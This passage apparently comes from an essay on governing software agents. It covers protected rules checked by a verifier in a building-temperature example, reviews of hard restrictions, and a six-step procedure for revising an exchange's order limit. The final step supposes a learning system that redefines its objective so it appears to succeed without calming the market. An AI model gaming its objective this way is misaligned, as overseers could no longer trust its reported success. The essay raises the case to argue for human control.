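One of the planned comparisons would also be hard to interpret. It compares agents that make laws enforced by software with agents that only have norms in their instructions. If the first group complied more, it might be because they had written the laws or because the software enforced them.

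The design also shows the danger of fixing numbers too early. Fee rates are among the settings that only people, not agents, can change. At the default rates, the system would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would soon have to change the rates. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the rates need recalibrating.

Ghoroghi offers a test for deciding which rules to protect. The governor compares the worst harm to people who have no say if the parties present can easily change the rule with the worst harm from rigidity and delay if they can't. If the first is worse, the governor should make the rule hard to change.

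His example is an office building where software agents represent the tenants, the building's operator and the electricity grid. The tenants' agent may raise the normal maximum temperature of 26 °C by one degree in return for payment, and only has to log its consent. An absolute maximum of 28 °C protects occupants who are not party to the deal, including those most vulnerable to heat. Changing this absolute maximum requires notice, agreement from every class of party and a person's signature.

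In an example from Ghoroghi, the grid's agent asks for a cut of 120 kilowatts on a hot afternoon. The operator's agent proposes to reduce the cooling, which would bring the top floor to a predicted 27.5 °C. The building's model can be wrong by 1.2 degrees. For the protected rule, the verifier (the software that checks each command) adds this full margin to the prediction, gets 28.7 °C and rejects the plan. A second plan cools the building beforehand and peaks at 26.7 °C, or 27.9 °C with the margin, and the verifier accepts it. The exchange takes 47 seconds, and nobody has to amend the protected rule in a hurry. The figures are illustrative, and Ghoroghi has not tested the design in a building.

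He also identifies a problem with reviewing hard restrictions. The thermometers show when the verifier has wrongly permitted a command, but a wrongly refused command never runs, so there is no measurement of what would have happened. A ban on large sell orders likewise produces no records of such orders, so the exchange can't learn from its data whether the ban is still necessary. Unless the exchange schedules a review, an unnecessary ban can last indefinitely.

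### A procedure for revising a norm

Suppose the exchange is considering whether to lower its limit from 100 orders a second to 80. It could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the trigger for a review in advance. If violent price swings normally occur once a month and are independent of one another, four or more in a month will happen by chance in about 2 per cent of months, or roughly once in four years. Four swings are therefore a reasonable trigger. The exchange should also review every hard restriction on a fixed date, since the records won't show when one has become unnecessary. A trigger starts a review and does not itself change the norm.

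2. Try the change on part of the market. Applying the new limit to half the firms would reveal little about price swings, because all the firms trade in the same market and a crash affects everyone. The exchange can instead apply it to a randomly chosen half of the shares and compare their prices with the rest. Firms may respond by moving their orders to the other shares, which would exaggerate the difference, so the exchange should also check whether prices across the whole market have become steadier.

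3. Wait before and after. Owners need notice, perhaps a month, to adapt their programs. Once the trial begins, the exchange should leave out the results until traders' behaviour has stopped drifting.

4. Publish each version of the norm with a number, the reasons for it, the exact starting time and the earliest date of the next change. Every trace should record which version was in force. On the first day of a new version, the exchange can fine only conduct that both versions forbid, so a program that sends 95 orders while the limit is changing has nothing to fear. A machine-readable rulebook like the one in the market experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would let programs read the new version directly.

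5. State the condition for reversal before the trial begins. The exchange might go back to 100 unless prices in the trial shares become at least a tenth steadier within six months. Violent swings are too rare for this comparison, as each half of the market would normally have about three in that time. A more frequent measure, such as the average price movement per minute, would work better. One bad day should not be enough for a reversal, because going back also unsettles the market. In an emergency the exchange can suspend trading at once, provided that the suspension ends automatically after an hour or so.

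6. Decide what the learning system may not change. It might be free to propose limits between 80 and 120. People should keep control of the system objective, the largest permitted penalty, the right of appeal and this procedure. If the learning system could change the objective, it could redefine a calm market as one where prices move by less than 10 per cent in a minute instead of 5, and so succeed without making the market any calmer.
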